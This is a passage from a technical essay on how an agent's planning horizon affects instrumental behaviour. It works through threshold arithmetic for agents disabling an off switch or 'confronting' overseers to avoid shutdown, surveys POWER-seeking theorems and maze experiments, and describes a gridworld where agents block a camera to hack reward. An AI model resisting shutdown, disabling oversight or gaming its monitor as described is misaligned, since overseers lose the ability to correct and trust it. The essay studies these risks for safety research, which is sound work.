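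evhub (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, defends the opposite position. (The name is the forum handle of Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher.) The post imagines a powerful optimiser that cares only about its next output, which it tries to match to the output of HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies who can consult further copies. The optimiser might reason about events years away, because HCH would, but only in order to match the answer.

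In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that a design for tiny machines that work together over days is far-sighted, regardless of how its designer works internally. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, reads this as a conservation law in which a plan can reliably bring about chosen distant effects only if something has reasoned about those effects, and Yudkowsky endorses that reading. dxu adds that a faithful imitation of a deceptive process will deceive, while an unfaithful one may lose the abilities that made the process worth imitating. evhub agrees that imitating a deceiver produces deception, but says designers should choose something honest to imitate.

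The proposal depends on what counts as a goal about outputs. Commenters on *IID vs Myopia* note that any goal about the world can be turned into a score for outputs by calculating each output's expected effect. For the proposal to work, then, the score must not depend on the output's consequences. It could instead measure how close the output is to a given answer.

TekhneMakre distinguishes between short-sightedness in an agent's training, objective, behaviour, thinking and values. On this account, an agent whose objective or behaviour reaches far into the future will by default think far ahead. An agent that thinks far ahead will by default have long-term values, and one with long-term values is almost certain to deceive. evhub agrees that long-term values would arise by default but denies that they must, and calls finding a training process that avoids them the hardest part of the plan.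 Redwood Research adds that an agent with mostly short-term goals and a few long-term ones may drift towards the long-term ones as it reflects, because a short-term goal, such as getting high reward now, gives it little reason to preserve that goal for the future.

The definition of an agent allows steep discounting. An AI could predict the next century accurately and still prefer one paperclip now to a hundred a minute from now. An exact solver with γ = 0 behaves this way on a small scale, but it cannot show how often training would produce such an agent. To find out, an experimenter would have to train many agents on tasks that require long-range prediction, using only one-step rewards, and then offer each agent a chance to give up reward now for more later. If the agents that predicted best also accepted most often, that would be evidence for convergence.

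## How short the horizon must be

Whether training tends to produce far-sighted agents is an open question, but for an exact solver the threshold is a matter of arithmetic.

### A switch-off at step 10

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until its operator switches it off at step 10. If it leaves the switch alone, it collects ten rewards, at steps 0 to 9. It can instead spend one step without reward disabling the switch, then receive 1 at every step forever.

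Suppose first that the agent can disable the switch only at step 0. Its two choices are worth:

Leave the switch alone: 1 + γ + … + γ⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)

Disable it: γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

By disabling the switch, the agent gives up a reward of 1 now and gains every reward from step 10 onwards, which together are worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). It therefore disables the switch when γ¹⁰ is greater than 1 − γ, which happens above a threshold of about γ = 0.835. At γ = 0.83, γ¹⁰ is 0.155 and 1 − γ is 0.17, so the agent leaves the switch alone. At γ = 0.84, they are 0.175 and 0.16, so it disables the switch.

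With a hard horizon, the agent just counts the rewards within it. Up to M = 10, leaving the switch alone brings M rewards and disabling it brings M − 1. At M = 11, both choices bring 10. At M = 12, disabling the switch brings 11 rewards while leaving it alone still brings 10, so M = 12 is the shortest horizon at which disabling it is the better choice.

If the agent can disable the switch at any time up to step 9, it can wait until leaving the switch alone would bring only one more reward of 1. Disabling it at step 9 brings γ/(1 − γ), which is larger when γ is above 0.5. With a hard horizon, both choices bring 1 when M = 2, but disabling brings 2 when M = 3 and leaving the switch alone still brings 1. The threshold for disabling the switch therefore falls from 12 to 3.

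The same calculation works for any amount of notice. If the agent has to act d steps before the shutdown, it does so when γ^d is greater than 1 − γ, or when M is at least d + 2.

| Steps left before shutdown | Disables if γ is above | Disables if M is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.755 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.835 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.967 | 102 |

The rule of thumb that an agent's horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps is a poor guide here. It gives about 6 steps at γ = 0.835 and about 30 at γ = 0.967, yet these agents are at the threshold for disabling switches due in 10 and 100 steps, respectively. The rewards after the shutdown are individually small, but they continue indefinitely. Ending the simulation at step 20 would raise the step-0 threshold for the 10-step switch only slightly, from 0.835 to about 0.847.

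A discounting agent will delay an unrewarded step if it can, because the step reduces its discounted return less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, the agent leaves the switch alone for nine steps and disables it at the last opportunity, so an experiment that stopped at step 8 would record the agent as cooperative. An agent with M = 3 has no reason to plan the act until its window reaches step 10.

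### An investment in higher pay

Gathering resources requires a longer sacrifice, and the benefit depends on what the resources are worth. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and can forgo it for 5 steps to receive 3 per step from then on. With discount factor γ, not investing is worth 1/(1 − γ) and investing is worth 3γ⁵/(1 − γ). The agent invests when γ⁵ is greater than 1/3, which means γ is above about 0.803. With a hard horizon of M steps, not investing yields M and investing yields 3(M − 5). The agent invests when M is greater than 7.5, so the threshold is 8 steps.

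If the investment raises pay only to 1.1, the conditions become γ⁵ > 1/1.1 and 1.1(M − 5) > M, so γ must exceed about 0.981 and M must be at least 56. An agent with M = 20 would make the other investment but not this one, so whether a horizon of 20 is short depends on which investments are available.

If the same five steps raised the reward per step to 1,000, an agent would invest at any γ above about 0.25, but the hard horizon's threshold would fall only to 6. A designer who knows how long the preparation takes, but not how much reward it might bring, can therefore rule out that investment with a hard horizon but not with any positive γ.

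### Acts that cost nothing

Suppose the agent could disable the switch at step 0 without losing any reward. The gain is still γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so the agent disables the switch at every γ above 0. When an instrumental act sacrifices no reward, lowering γ therefore cannot prevent it unless γ reaches 0. Shortening the horizon M can, since an agent with M = 10 never counts step 10, when the benefit begins.

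At γ = 0, the agent gains exactly nothing by disabling the switch. It is then indifferent, so its choice reflects how the program breaks ties, not a motive. If the program takes the first action on its list, the order of the list decides whether the agent disables the switch, while random tie-breaking makes the agent disable it about half the time.

Very low values of γ can also be misleading. At γ = 0.1 the gain is about one ten-billionth of a single step's reward, and a solver that stops once its estimates change by less than a millionth may treat that as a tie. The experimenter would then record a threshold caused by the solver's tolerance.

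If disabling the switch carries a small penalty, an agent with γ = 0 strictly prefers to leave it alone. The agent would disable the switch only if γ exceeded a positive threshold, which is about 0.47 for a penalty of one thousandth of a step's reward.

### When the shutdown date is uncertain

Operators do not usually announce a shutdown date in advance. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (January 2026) models an agent that has a fixed probability p of being permanently shut down at each step. The agent earns the same reward for each step it runs. It can also "confront" its overseers, which takes one step without reward, may carry a further cost C, and permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

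Counting a step's pay as 1, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and confronting is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. When C = 0, the two are equal if

γ(1 − γ(1 − p)) = 1 − γ

which rearranges to (1 − γ)² = pγ². Taking square roots gives a critical discount factor of

γ* = 1/(1 + √p)

The paper writes this in the equivalent form (1 − √p)/(1 − p). Above γ*, the agent confronts.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Average steps until shutdown | Critical γ | 1/(1 − γ) at that value |
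|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.586 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.760 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.909 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.990 | 101 |

The last column grows only with the square root of the agent's expected lifetime. An agent that expects to run for 10,000 steps will act to preserve itself even if its horizon, by the rule of thumb, is only slightly more than 100 steps. A hard horizon behaves similarly, with a threshold of M = 15 at p = 1%.

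As p approaches 100%, the critical value approaches 0.5, the same as for an agent that has waited until step 9 and is certain to be shut down after one more reward. However, an agent that knows its shutdown date puts off disabling the switch, while one that could be shut down at any step gains nothing by waiting, so it disables the switch either immediately or never.

A positive cost raises the threshold. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the agent would give up to 48.75 steps' pay to confront. With γ = 0.9 and p = 10%, it would give up to about 3.7. An agent with γ = 0.5 would not confront even at C = 0 unless shutdown were certain, because it would still lose a step's pay.

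These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds and that the agent's reward afterwards is the same as before. If half of all attempts failed and led to immediate shutdown, the critical value at p = 1% would rise from 0.909 to 0.990. If the agent could keep working while it disabled the switch, it would lose no reward by confronting, and there would be no critical value. The model also fixes p in advance, although overseers who distrust an agent are likely to shut it down more readily. Raising p from 1% to 10% lowers the critical value from 0.909 to 0.760, so the more readily overseers shut an agent down, the more short-sighted it must be.

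The paper also uses Turner and colleagues' theorems to argue that almost any misaligned agent will have a positive incentive to confront. Its own formula shows that this holds only for agents whose γ is above the critical value.

### Search error and a measured threshold

A simulated agent switches policies at the calculated threshold only if it plans accurately. In the sweep by Lamont and colleagues, the agent should have switched from the small rewards to the large one at a γ of about 0.36, but it still wasn't choosing consistently at 0.5. They point out that the two policies differ little in value at that setting.

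The difference is small only on the scale the search used. At γ = 0.5, the large reward is worth about 31 and ten steps of small rewards about 8. But the search divides every value by its depth times the range of possible rewards, here 10 × 1,000, which shrinks the gap of about 23 to 0.0023. It then adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. For an action tried in 100 of the 10,000 samples, the bonus is about 0.003, enough to hide the gap. The scaled gap is only 0.0004 at γ = 0.4 and 0.0068 at γ = 0.6. Random trials also make waiting look worse than it is, because after a correct first move they make the other five correct moves only once in 32 attempts.

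The search depth of 10 cuts off planning after ten steps in every run, including the one with γ = 1. From γ = 0.6 upwards, some of the agent's recorded plans were five steps towards the large reward followed by five small rewards, because a second large reward lay beyond the tenth step. The agent replanned as it went and never carried out the second half of these plans, so in this environment the cutoff distorted its plans but not its actions. In the step-0 version of the switch example, the cutoff would change the actions too. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead counts ten rewards for leaving the switch alone and nine for disabling it, so it would not disable the switch at any γ, and a sweep over γ would show no threshold.

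Lamont and colleagues also tested a discount that weakens as the run goes on, weighting the reward at step t by t^(−1.01). The agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, then began to mix in the large one, and finally pursued only the large one. Such an agent can change its behaviour mid-run without anyone changing a setting, so good behaviour early on doesn't guarantee good behaviour later. Search error probably also affected the timing. By the published formula, the large reward is worth about 164 at the first step, against about 10 for seven small ones, so an exact planner would have pursued it from the start.

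### More than one threshold

The switch, the investment and the confrontation each have a single threshold because all the losses come before all the gains. For any act, the loss or gain at each step is the difference between what the agent earns by doing it and by not doing it. For the switch at step 0, these differences are −1, then nine zeros, then +1 forever. If the differences change sign only once, from minus to plus, their running total can rise above zero only once, so there is at most one threshold in M. There is also at most one threshold in γ, by Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive roots of a polynomial to the number of sign changes in its coefficients.

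When rewards change sign more than once, looking further ahead can reverse a choice and then reverse it back. An appendix to *MONA* by Farquhar and colleagues describes a problem with one decision, to go up or down, followed by three rewards. The rewards are +1, −10 and +100 on the upper path, and −1, +10 and −100 on the lower one. An agent that looks one step ahead goes up and ends with a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead goes down and ends with −91.

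| M | Up | Down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | up |
| 2 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −1 + 10 = 9 | down |
| 3 | −9 + 100 = 91 | 9 − 100 = −91 | up |

If going up meant disabling a switch, the agents with M = 1 and M = 3 would disable it, but the agent with M = 2 would leave it alone. A safe result at one horizon therefore does not guarantee a safe result at shorter ones. This is a reason to test many values of M, as Farquhar and colleagues do in their gridworld. They also conclude that only optimising over the whole task guarantees the highest total reward, and that claiming less myopic agents get more reward requires strong assumptions about their environments.

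With these rewards, a sweep of γ would not show the reversal. The discounted return from going up exceeds the return from going down by 2(1 − 10γ + 100γ²), which is positive for every γ, so a discounting agent always goes up.

With other rewards, a choice can reverse and then reverse back as γ rises, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 50 and −50. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example with three actions. The first is worth 1 immediately, the second 6γ − 8γ², and the third (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is best up to γ = 0.25, the second is best between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first is best again above 0.5, though the third ties with it at 0.75. They also prove that for any list of switching points, however long, there is a world in which the better of two policies changes at each of them, so no fixed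 grid of γ values is guaranteed to catch every change.

The size of the world limits how many times an agent's best choice can change as γ rises. In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) compare policies that differ in a single state, using polynomials of degree at most n − 1, where n is the number of states. If the agent has only one decision, between two actions, its choice can therefore change at most n − 1 times. For a small, fully known world, an experimenter could calculate the changes instead of searching for them. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an older method that divides the whole range of γ into intervals within which the best policy stays the same, but they know of no available implementation and no guarantee on its running time.

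### Where the best policy stops changing

In a finite world, the reversals end before γ reaches 1. The value of any fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies can cross only finitely many times. Grand-Clément and Petrik use the term "Blackwell discount factor", after the statistician David Blackwell, for the value of γ above which the set of best policies no longer changes. It is 0.6 for the three-state machine and about 0.835 for the switch at step 0. In the three-action example it is 0.75, because of the tie there.

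Grand-Clément and Petrik prove an upper limit on this value that requires only the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. For the three-state machine, their formula puts the Blackwell discount factor below 1 − 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹, a number that standard computer arithmetic rounds to 1. The bound that Allamigeon and colleagues published in October 2026 is far tighter. In a world with n states, whole-number rewards no larger than W, and probabilities that are all multiples of 1/D, it guarantees that (1 − γ)/γ at the Blackwell discount factor is at least

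1 / (4 × W × Dⁿ⁻¹ × B)

where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1. The three-state machine has n = 3, W = 3, D = 1 and B = 6, so the right-hand side is 1/72 and the Blackwell discount factor is at most 72/73, or about 0.986. For the switch at step 0, which takes 12 states to describe, the limit is about 0.99985.

Some worlds do have thresholds that close to 1. In one family of examples from Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can repeatedly pay for a small chance of a permanent income. With 10 states and probabilities in tenths, each attempt costs 1 and has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to an income of 1 per step forever. The agent starts paying only when its horizon 1/(1 − γ) reaches about a billion steps. The factor Dⁿ⁻¹ in the bound is exact for this family, so general bounds for worlds with random events cannot improve much. The bound also requires a limit on the precision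 of the rewards. If the five-step investment raised pay to 1.001, the threshold would be 0.9998, and smaller raises would push it arbitrarily close to 1.

A designer can end a sweep at the bound, because any agent with a higher γ chooses as an endlessly patient one would in that world. The bound does not identify a safe γ, because it limits only the last change in the best policy. Safety depends on when the instrumental act first appears, which may be at a much lower γ. The last change may also have nothing to do with the act. For example, an agent could start disabling its switch at γ = 0.5 and then change some harmless detail of its route at 0.99.

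In some cases, the limit on γ is lower if the agent only has to achieve the best long-run average reward. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, examines when a discounting agent is certain to do this. In one example, the agent chooses between an income of 1 a step and a slightly lower income with a one-off bonus. It takes the higher income once γ exceeds 1 − (income gap / bonus), so a gap of 0.1 and a bonus of 5 give a threshold of 0.98. Boone's general formula similarly compares the gap in average reward with temporary gains and losses. For the investment that raises pay to 1.1, it gives a limit of 0.990, compared with the true threshold of 0.981 and the bound of 0.9994 from Allamigeon and colleagues.

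Boone's general formula requires checking every inferior policy, which is impractical in a large world. Boone also gives a version that is quick to compute, but it applies only if the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. Permanent shutdown breaks that condition because an agent that is off never returns to any other state.

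## What changes when the discount factor is swept in mazes

Each threshold so far was calculated for a known reward function. When an agent's goal is unknown, an experimenter can measure how useful each position would be across many possible goals, and how this changes with γ. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure of this usefulness called POWER.

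### How to calculate POWER

The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

The reward function R gives each state a reward, and V(s, γ) is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent starting in s would collect by acting optimally for R. The average is over many randomly drawn reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining sum into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

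Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for the small world described earlier, with its two rooms and shutdown state. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either, so its POWER there is the average of the higher of two draws, 2/3. The left room also has two states, but the agent cannot stay in the top one, so if that state has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. Its POWER from the bottom state is therefore (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

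| Position | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left room | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Right room | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The two rooms are equally useful to a very short-sighted agent because each offers a choice of two states for the next step. The left room becomes less useful as γ rises and the forced returns begin to matter.

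### Results for every γ and results near 1

At γ = 0, POWER depends only on the next step. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in this case, the move that gains the most POWER leads to the state with the most immediate successors. The proof assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes in the current state and the states it leads to, and that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

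Near γ = 1, POWER depends mainly on where the agent can end up in the long run, so raising γ can reverse the ranking of states. Suppose a hall has three exits that all lead to the same final room, while a porch has two exits to rooms where the agent can stay. With rewards between 0 and 1, the hall's POWER is 0.75 − 0.25γ and the porch's is 2/3 at every γ. The hall is more useful when γ is below 1/3, and the porch is more useful when γ is above it.

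Some of the theorems hold for every γ. Turner and colleagues prove that a state has at least as much POWER as another, for most reward functions, if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of the other's. "Most" here means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first state as favour the second. Under similar conditions, the action that keeps more options open is also optimal at least as often. The copy must be exact, a requirement they describe as hard to satisfy. They rule out an overall tie only for γ strictly between 0 and 1, and only if the extra options include one that is uniquely best for some reward function.

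Other theorems require less symmetry but apply only at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward and ignores temporary gains and losses. One of these is the best-known result about shutdown, which states that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state that they would never leave, such as shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's score.

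Because POWER changes continuously with the discount factor γ, an action that strictly gains POWER at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues do not say how close, and they leave open whether the results about optimal actions also extend to γ near 1. Their statement that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

We can see the difference in the small world by calculating how often each first move is best when rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

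| First move | Best at γ = 0 | Best near γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 33% | 24% |
| Go left | 33% | 29% |
| Go right | 33% | 47% |

A fully myopic agent compares only the rewards of the three states it could enter next. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent shuts itself down for a third of reward functions. An extremely patient agent still does so for almost a quarter, so the tendency to avoid shutdown in this world is modest.

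### One agent in a maze

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured POWER in simulated mazes. Harris drew many random reward functions, again with each cell's reward between 0 and 1, and used value iteration to find the best policy for each one. Averaging the results gave the POWER of every cell. Harris repeated this for values of γ from 0.01 to 0.99.

The smaller maze had 31 cells, and the agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was. At γ = 0.01, POWER depended almost entirely on how many cells the agent could occupy at the next step. With n cells available, the highest of n reward draws averages n/(n + 1), which gives about 0.67 for a dead end, 0.75 for a corridor and 0.80 for a junction with three exits. Junctions were about equally useful wherever they were.

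At high γ, the best positions were a few cells near the middle of the maze. One junction near the edge was at least 10 steps from the farthest corner, while a central junction with the same number of exits was within 7 steps of every cell. This difference mattered only to the far-sighted agent. Harris found the same pattern in an irregular grid of 220 cells, where local features dominated at low γ and longer distances dominated at high γ.

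The colours in the animated sweep mark the highest and lowest POWER at each value of γ, so they show how cells rank, not how much they differ. In a maze where the agent can always walk back, the differences shrink as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most 0.01, and no cell is more than 0.07 below the central junction. At γ = 0.01, the gap between a junction and a dead end is about 0.13. Turner also proves that at γ = 1, POWER is the same everywhere if every state can reach every other.

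Harris also says that POWER always increases with the planning horizon. This is true in these mazes, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in general. In the left room of the small world, POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.583 as the horizon grows.

### What is useful and what an agent does

In the sweep, instrumental value depends more on nearby options as the horizon shortens, but it doesn't disappear. Even at γ = 0.01, a junction is more useful than a dead end, though this doesn't mean that a short-sighted agent will seek out junctions.

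Rearranging the formula for POWER shows why. On average, the value of entering a state is its own reward plus γ/(1 − γ) times its POWER. At γ = 0 the second term disappears, so the agent ignores POWER. At γ = 0.01 the multiplier is about 0.01, and a junction's higher POWER makes entering it worth only 0.0013 more than entering a dead end. The rewards of two cells typically differ by about 0.33, so the agent will nearly always go to the cell with the higher reward.

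Suppose the maze also had a permanent shutdown state with a POWER of 0.5. The agent could walk back from a poor position in the maze, but not from shutdown.

| | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| POWER of the central junction | about 0.80 | between 0.91 and 0.97 |
| POWER of shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| γ/(1 − γ) | about 0.01 | 99 |
| Average future reward lost by shutting down | about 0.003 | at least 40 |

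Shutdown looks only somewhat worse for the far-sighted agent than for the short-sighted one when measured by POWER alone, but it is more than 10,000 times worse when measured by the reward at stake. The short-sighted agent's motive of 0.003 would still be enough to make it avoid shutdown if doing so meant giving up no reward, as the threshold arithmetic showed, but almost any loss of reward would outweigh it.

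Even for patient agents, gaining POWER is not always the best choice. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north lets the agent reach three final states, while going north-east leads more directly to two of them. Near γ = 1, the northern position has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern one 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the northern route is a detour unless the third final state is the best.

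A low γ does not rule out any particular behaviour. Turner and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for some reward function at one γ between 0 and 1, then for every other γ in that range, some reward function makes it optimal. Shortening the horizon therefore restricts what an agent does only if its reward function stays the same.

A direct test would track POWER along the paths that agents take. In the comments on the maze post, Harris proposes this test and predicts that POWER would rise as agents move towards junctions, then fall as they commit to a goal.

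### Two agents in the same maze

A follow-up, *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo [simonsdsuo], 2022), puts two agents in the 31-cell maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learns its best policies alone. The experimenters then freeze those policies, and the AI agent learns the best response to each. The agents' goals are statistically independent, but each agent's reward depends on where both agents are.

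The experimenters calculated each agent's POWER for all 961 combinations of positions and measured the correlation between the two agents' values. A negative correlation means that positions useful to one agent tend to be bad for the other, which they call instrumental misalignment. They then forbade the agents from occupying the same cell, so that one could block the other.

| | Agents may overlap | Agents may not overlap |
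|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents from overlapping made the short-sighted agents less misaligned. Each agent now lost options when the other stood next to it, so both did better in positions that kept them apart. In one comparison without the rule, the human agent's POWER was higher with the AI agent beside it in a corridor (0.680) than with the AI agent farther away at a junction (0.653). With the rule, the human agent's POWER was lower in the corridor position (0.640) than in the junction position (0.651).

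The same rule increased misalignment for the far-sighted agents. The AI agent could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner by standing at the entrance, and the AI agent's POWER was highest in positions from which it could do this. Harris and simonsdsuo report that signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they describe the observation as anecdotal and did not publish the data.

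When the agents could overlap, the far-sighted pair was less misaligned than the short-sighted pair. When they could not, the two pairs were equally misaligned. These results do not support a simple rule that longer horizons create more conflict, but they come from only one maze and two values of γ. Forbidding overlap also removed 31 of the 961 combinations from the calculation, which may account for part of the change.

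The trap is another useful option that the agent may not use. To block the corridor, the AI agent has to stand at the corridor's entrance and give up other options. Harris says in the comments that the AI agent preferred to keep its options open, although it still gained POWER from being able to set the trap.

### A sweep with an off switch

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) varied γ in a set of gridworlds that included an off switch. Its purpose was to test a penalty for side effects, not to study short-sightedness. The penalised agent earns reward for its task but loses some whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other, randomly chosen goals. The parameter λ controls the size of the penalty.

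In the off-switch task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, but the episode ends unless it disables the switch within two steps. It cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and fail the task. A sweep varied γ, λ and the number of other goals for one version of the agent, which learned by trial and error without a model of its world.

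The discount factor mattered elsewhere. At low γ, the agent's ability to pursue the other goals depended heavily on its immediate surroundings, so it incurred a large penalty just for moving. In a task where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, the best γ was about 0.996. Higher values made the penalty harder to learn.

The paper reports no effect of γ on the off-switch task. The agent disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, a setting at which it would never end an episode by reaching the goal in any of the tasks. The designers attribute the failure to how the penalty compares acting with waiting. Suppose the only other goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, while waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is based on the difference of 1, even though disabling the switch secures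 all the later reward for staying on. A version that planned ahead and compared the results several steps later left the switch alone.

This sweep could not isolate the effect of short-sightedness because the same γ affected both how the agent pursued its task and how its penalty was calculated. If an agent stopped disabling the switch at low γ, the cause could have been either a weaker incentive to reach the goal or a larger penalty.

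### Thorstad's criticism

The theorems about POWER concern counts of reward functions. Applying them to the AI systems that people will build requires a further step, which the philosopher David Thorstad challenges in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

One objection is that the theorems establish too little. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and those goals might include helping people or saving whales. Keeping options open is also much less extreme than permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents doing the latter, and Thorstad finds little support for that in the theorems.

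Another objection is that a designer could reverse the result by redesigning the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. In the small world, replacing the shutdown state with a ten-state Dreamland would raise the share of reward functions that favour this option near γ = 1 from 24% to 76%. At γ = 0 the share would remain one third, since a myopic agent considers only the first state it enters. If real agents would behave this way, designers could easily remove the danger. But if they would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, the number of states in a model is poor evidence about what agents will do.

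Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards. Shuffling the preferences of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could produce someone who would rather rob her. That doesn't mean the person was lucky to turn out kind, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Training doesn't assign them at random either, so a tendency among shuffled reward functions may not hold among trained agents.

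Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They acknowledge that some reward functions are likelier than others, that designers try to choose good ones, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They reply that good reward functions may still be hard to specify. On this reading, the theorems describe what to expect from a carelessly chosen goal, and designers have to show that their training does better. Turner later extended the results beyond optimal agents to many decision-making procedures that a designer can redirect towards different goals, and argues that useful training methods often work this way.

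The reply supports a warning, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. The Dreamland example shows how strongly the counts depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Harris's maps have the same weakness, since they average over rewards that are independent from cell to cell, while real goals usually give similar rewards to similar situations.

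A stronger defence of the concern about shutdown derives a particular agent's motive from its own reward function and horizon, as in the switch-off example, instead of relying on counting. An experimenter can test this by giving an agent one specified task and varying how far ahead it looks.

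## The horizon sweep in the camera-blocking gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, varying the agent's horizon from a single step to the whole episode. The agent has one task and one way to cheat at it. Armstrong (2015) had sketched the idea in *A toy model of the control problem*, where a robot pushes blocks into a hole although its programmers want only one block there. *DQN agent in toy control problem*, an attempt to implement this sketch, describes a 5 × 7 grid with six blocks, which is larger than DeepMind's version.

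### The job and the cheat

Camera Dropbox is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera outside the grid looks along the bottom row towards the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 at every step. An episode lasts up to 50 steps but ends as soon as the camera sees a box go in, so an agent that behaves as intended delivers one box. To cheat, the agent pushes one box into the bottom row to block the camera's view, then pushes the other box in unseen and comes back for the first.

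Blocking the camera is the instrumental act that lets the agent get the extra box. That box is worth 1, enough to offset the penalty for 100 more steps, and the episode has only 50. An agent that counts every reward in the episode will therefore cheat from any starting position that leaves it enough time.

### How the agent plans

The agent plans by value iteration, with a moving window that covers M rewards. With M = 50 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with M = 1 and approval reward it is MONA. (A general formula in the same paper adds up the rewards from the present step to M steps later, which makes M + 1 of them, so its M is one lower for the same agent.)

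A one-step agent depends on approval scores to choose where to go. To produce them, Farquhar and colleagues wrote another reward function for the behaviour they wanted, with 1 for the first box and −1 for any box after it. They found the best policy for that function and used the total reward it would go on to collect from each position as the approval score. The agent never receives the intended reward directly.

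The general formula includes approval only once, at the end of the window, in place of all the rewards the agent no longer counts. An agent that collected approval at every step could do well by staying beside the hole.

This overseer is unrealistically good, because a designer who could write down the intended reward could train the agent on it directly. Farquhar and colleagues use it as a baseline, then make it worse by adding random errors to its scores.

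### From failure to hacking

With perfect approval, the fully myopic agent pushes in one box and never blocks the camera. As M grows, the agent hacks from more starting positions. When approval is poor or absent, the agent also fails to deliver any box at some low values of M, and the intended behaviour appears between those values and the higher ones where it hacks. The paper presents these results only as charts of how often each outcome occurs at each horizon, and doesn't state the values of M at which the outcomes change.

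We can work out the boundaries by hand for a single starting position. We number the columns from the left and the rows from the bottom, so the hole is at (1, 1). Box A is at (2, 2), box B is at (3, 3), and the agent is at (2, 3), directly above A. We assume that the agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and that only boxes block the camera.

The honest solution takes 4 moves. The agent pushes A down into the bottom row, walks round to its right side in two moves, and pushes it left into the hole. This earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96.

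The shortest hack takes 14 moves. It also begins with the agent pushing A into the bottom row, but the agent leaves A there to block the camera. The agent then walks round to the right of B, pushes B to the left edge, and pushes it down into the hole on move 10. Then it goes back for A. The total reward is 2 − 0.14 = 1.86.

| Horizon M | Without approval | With perfect approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | no reward within reach, so all moves tie | delivers one box |
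| 4 to 11 | delivers one box | delivers one box |
| 12 or more | hacks | hacks |

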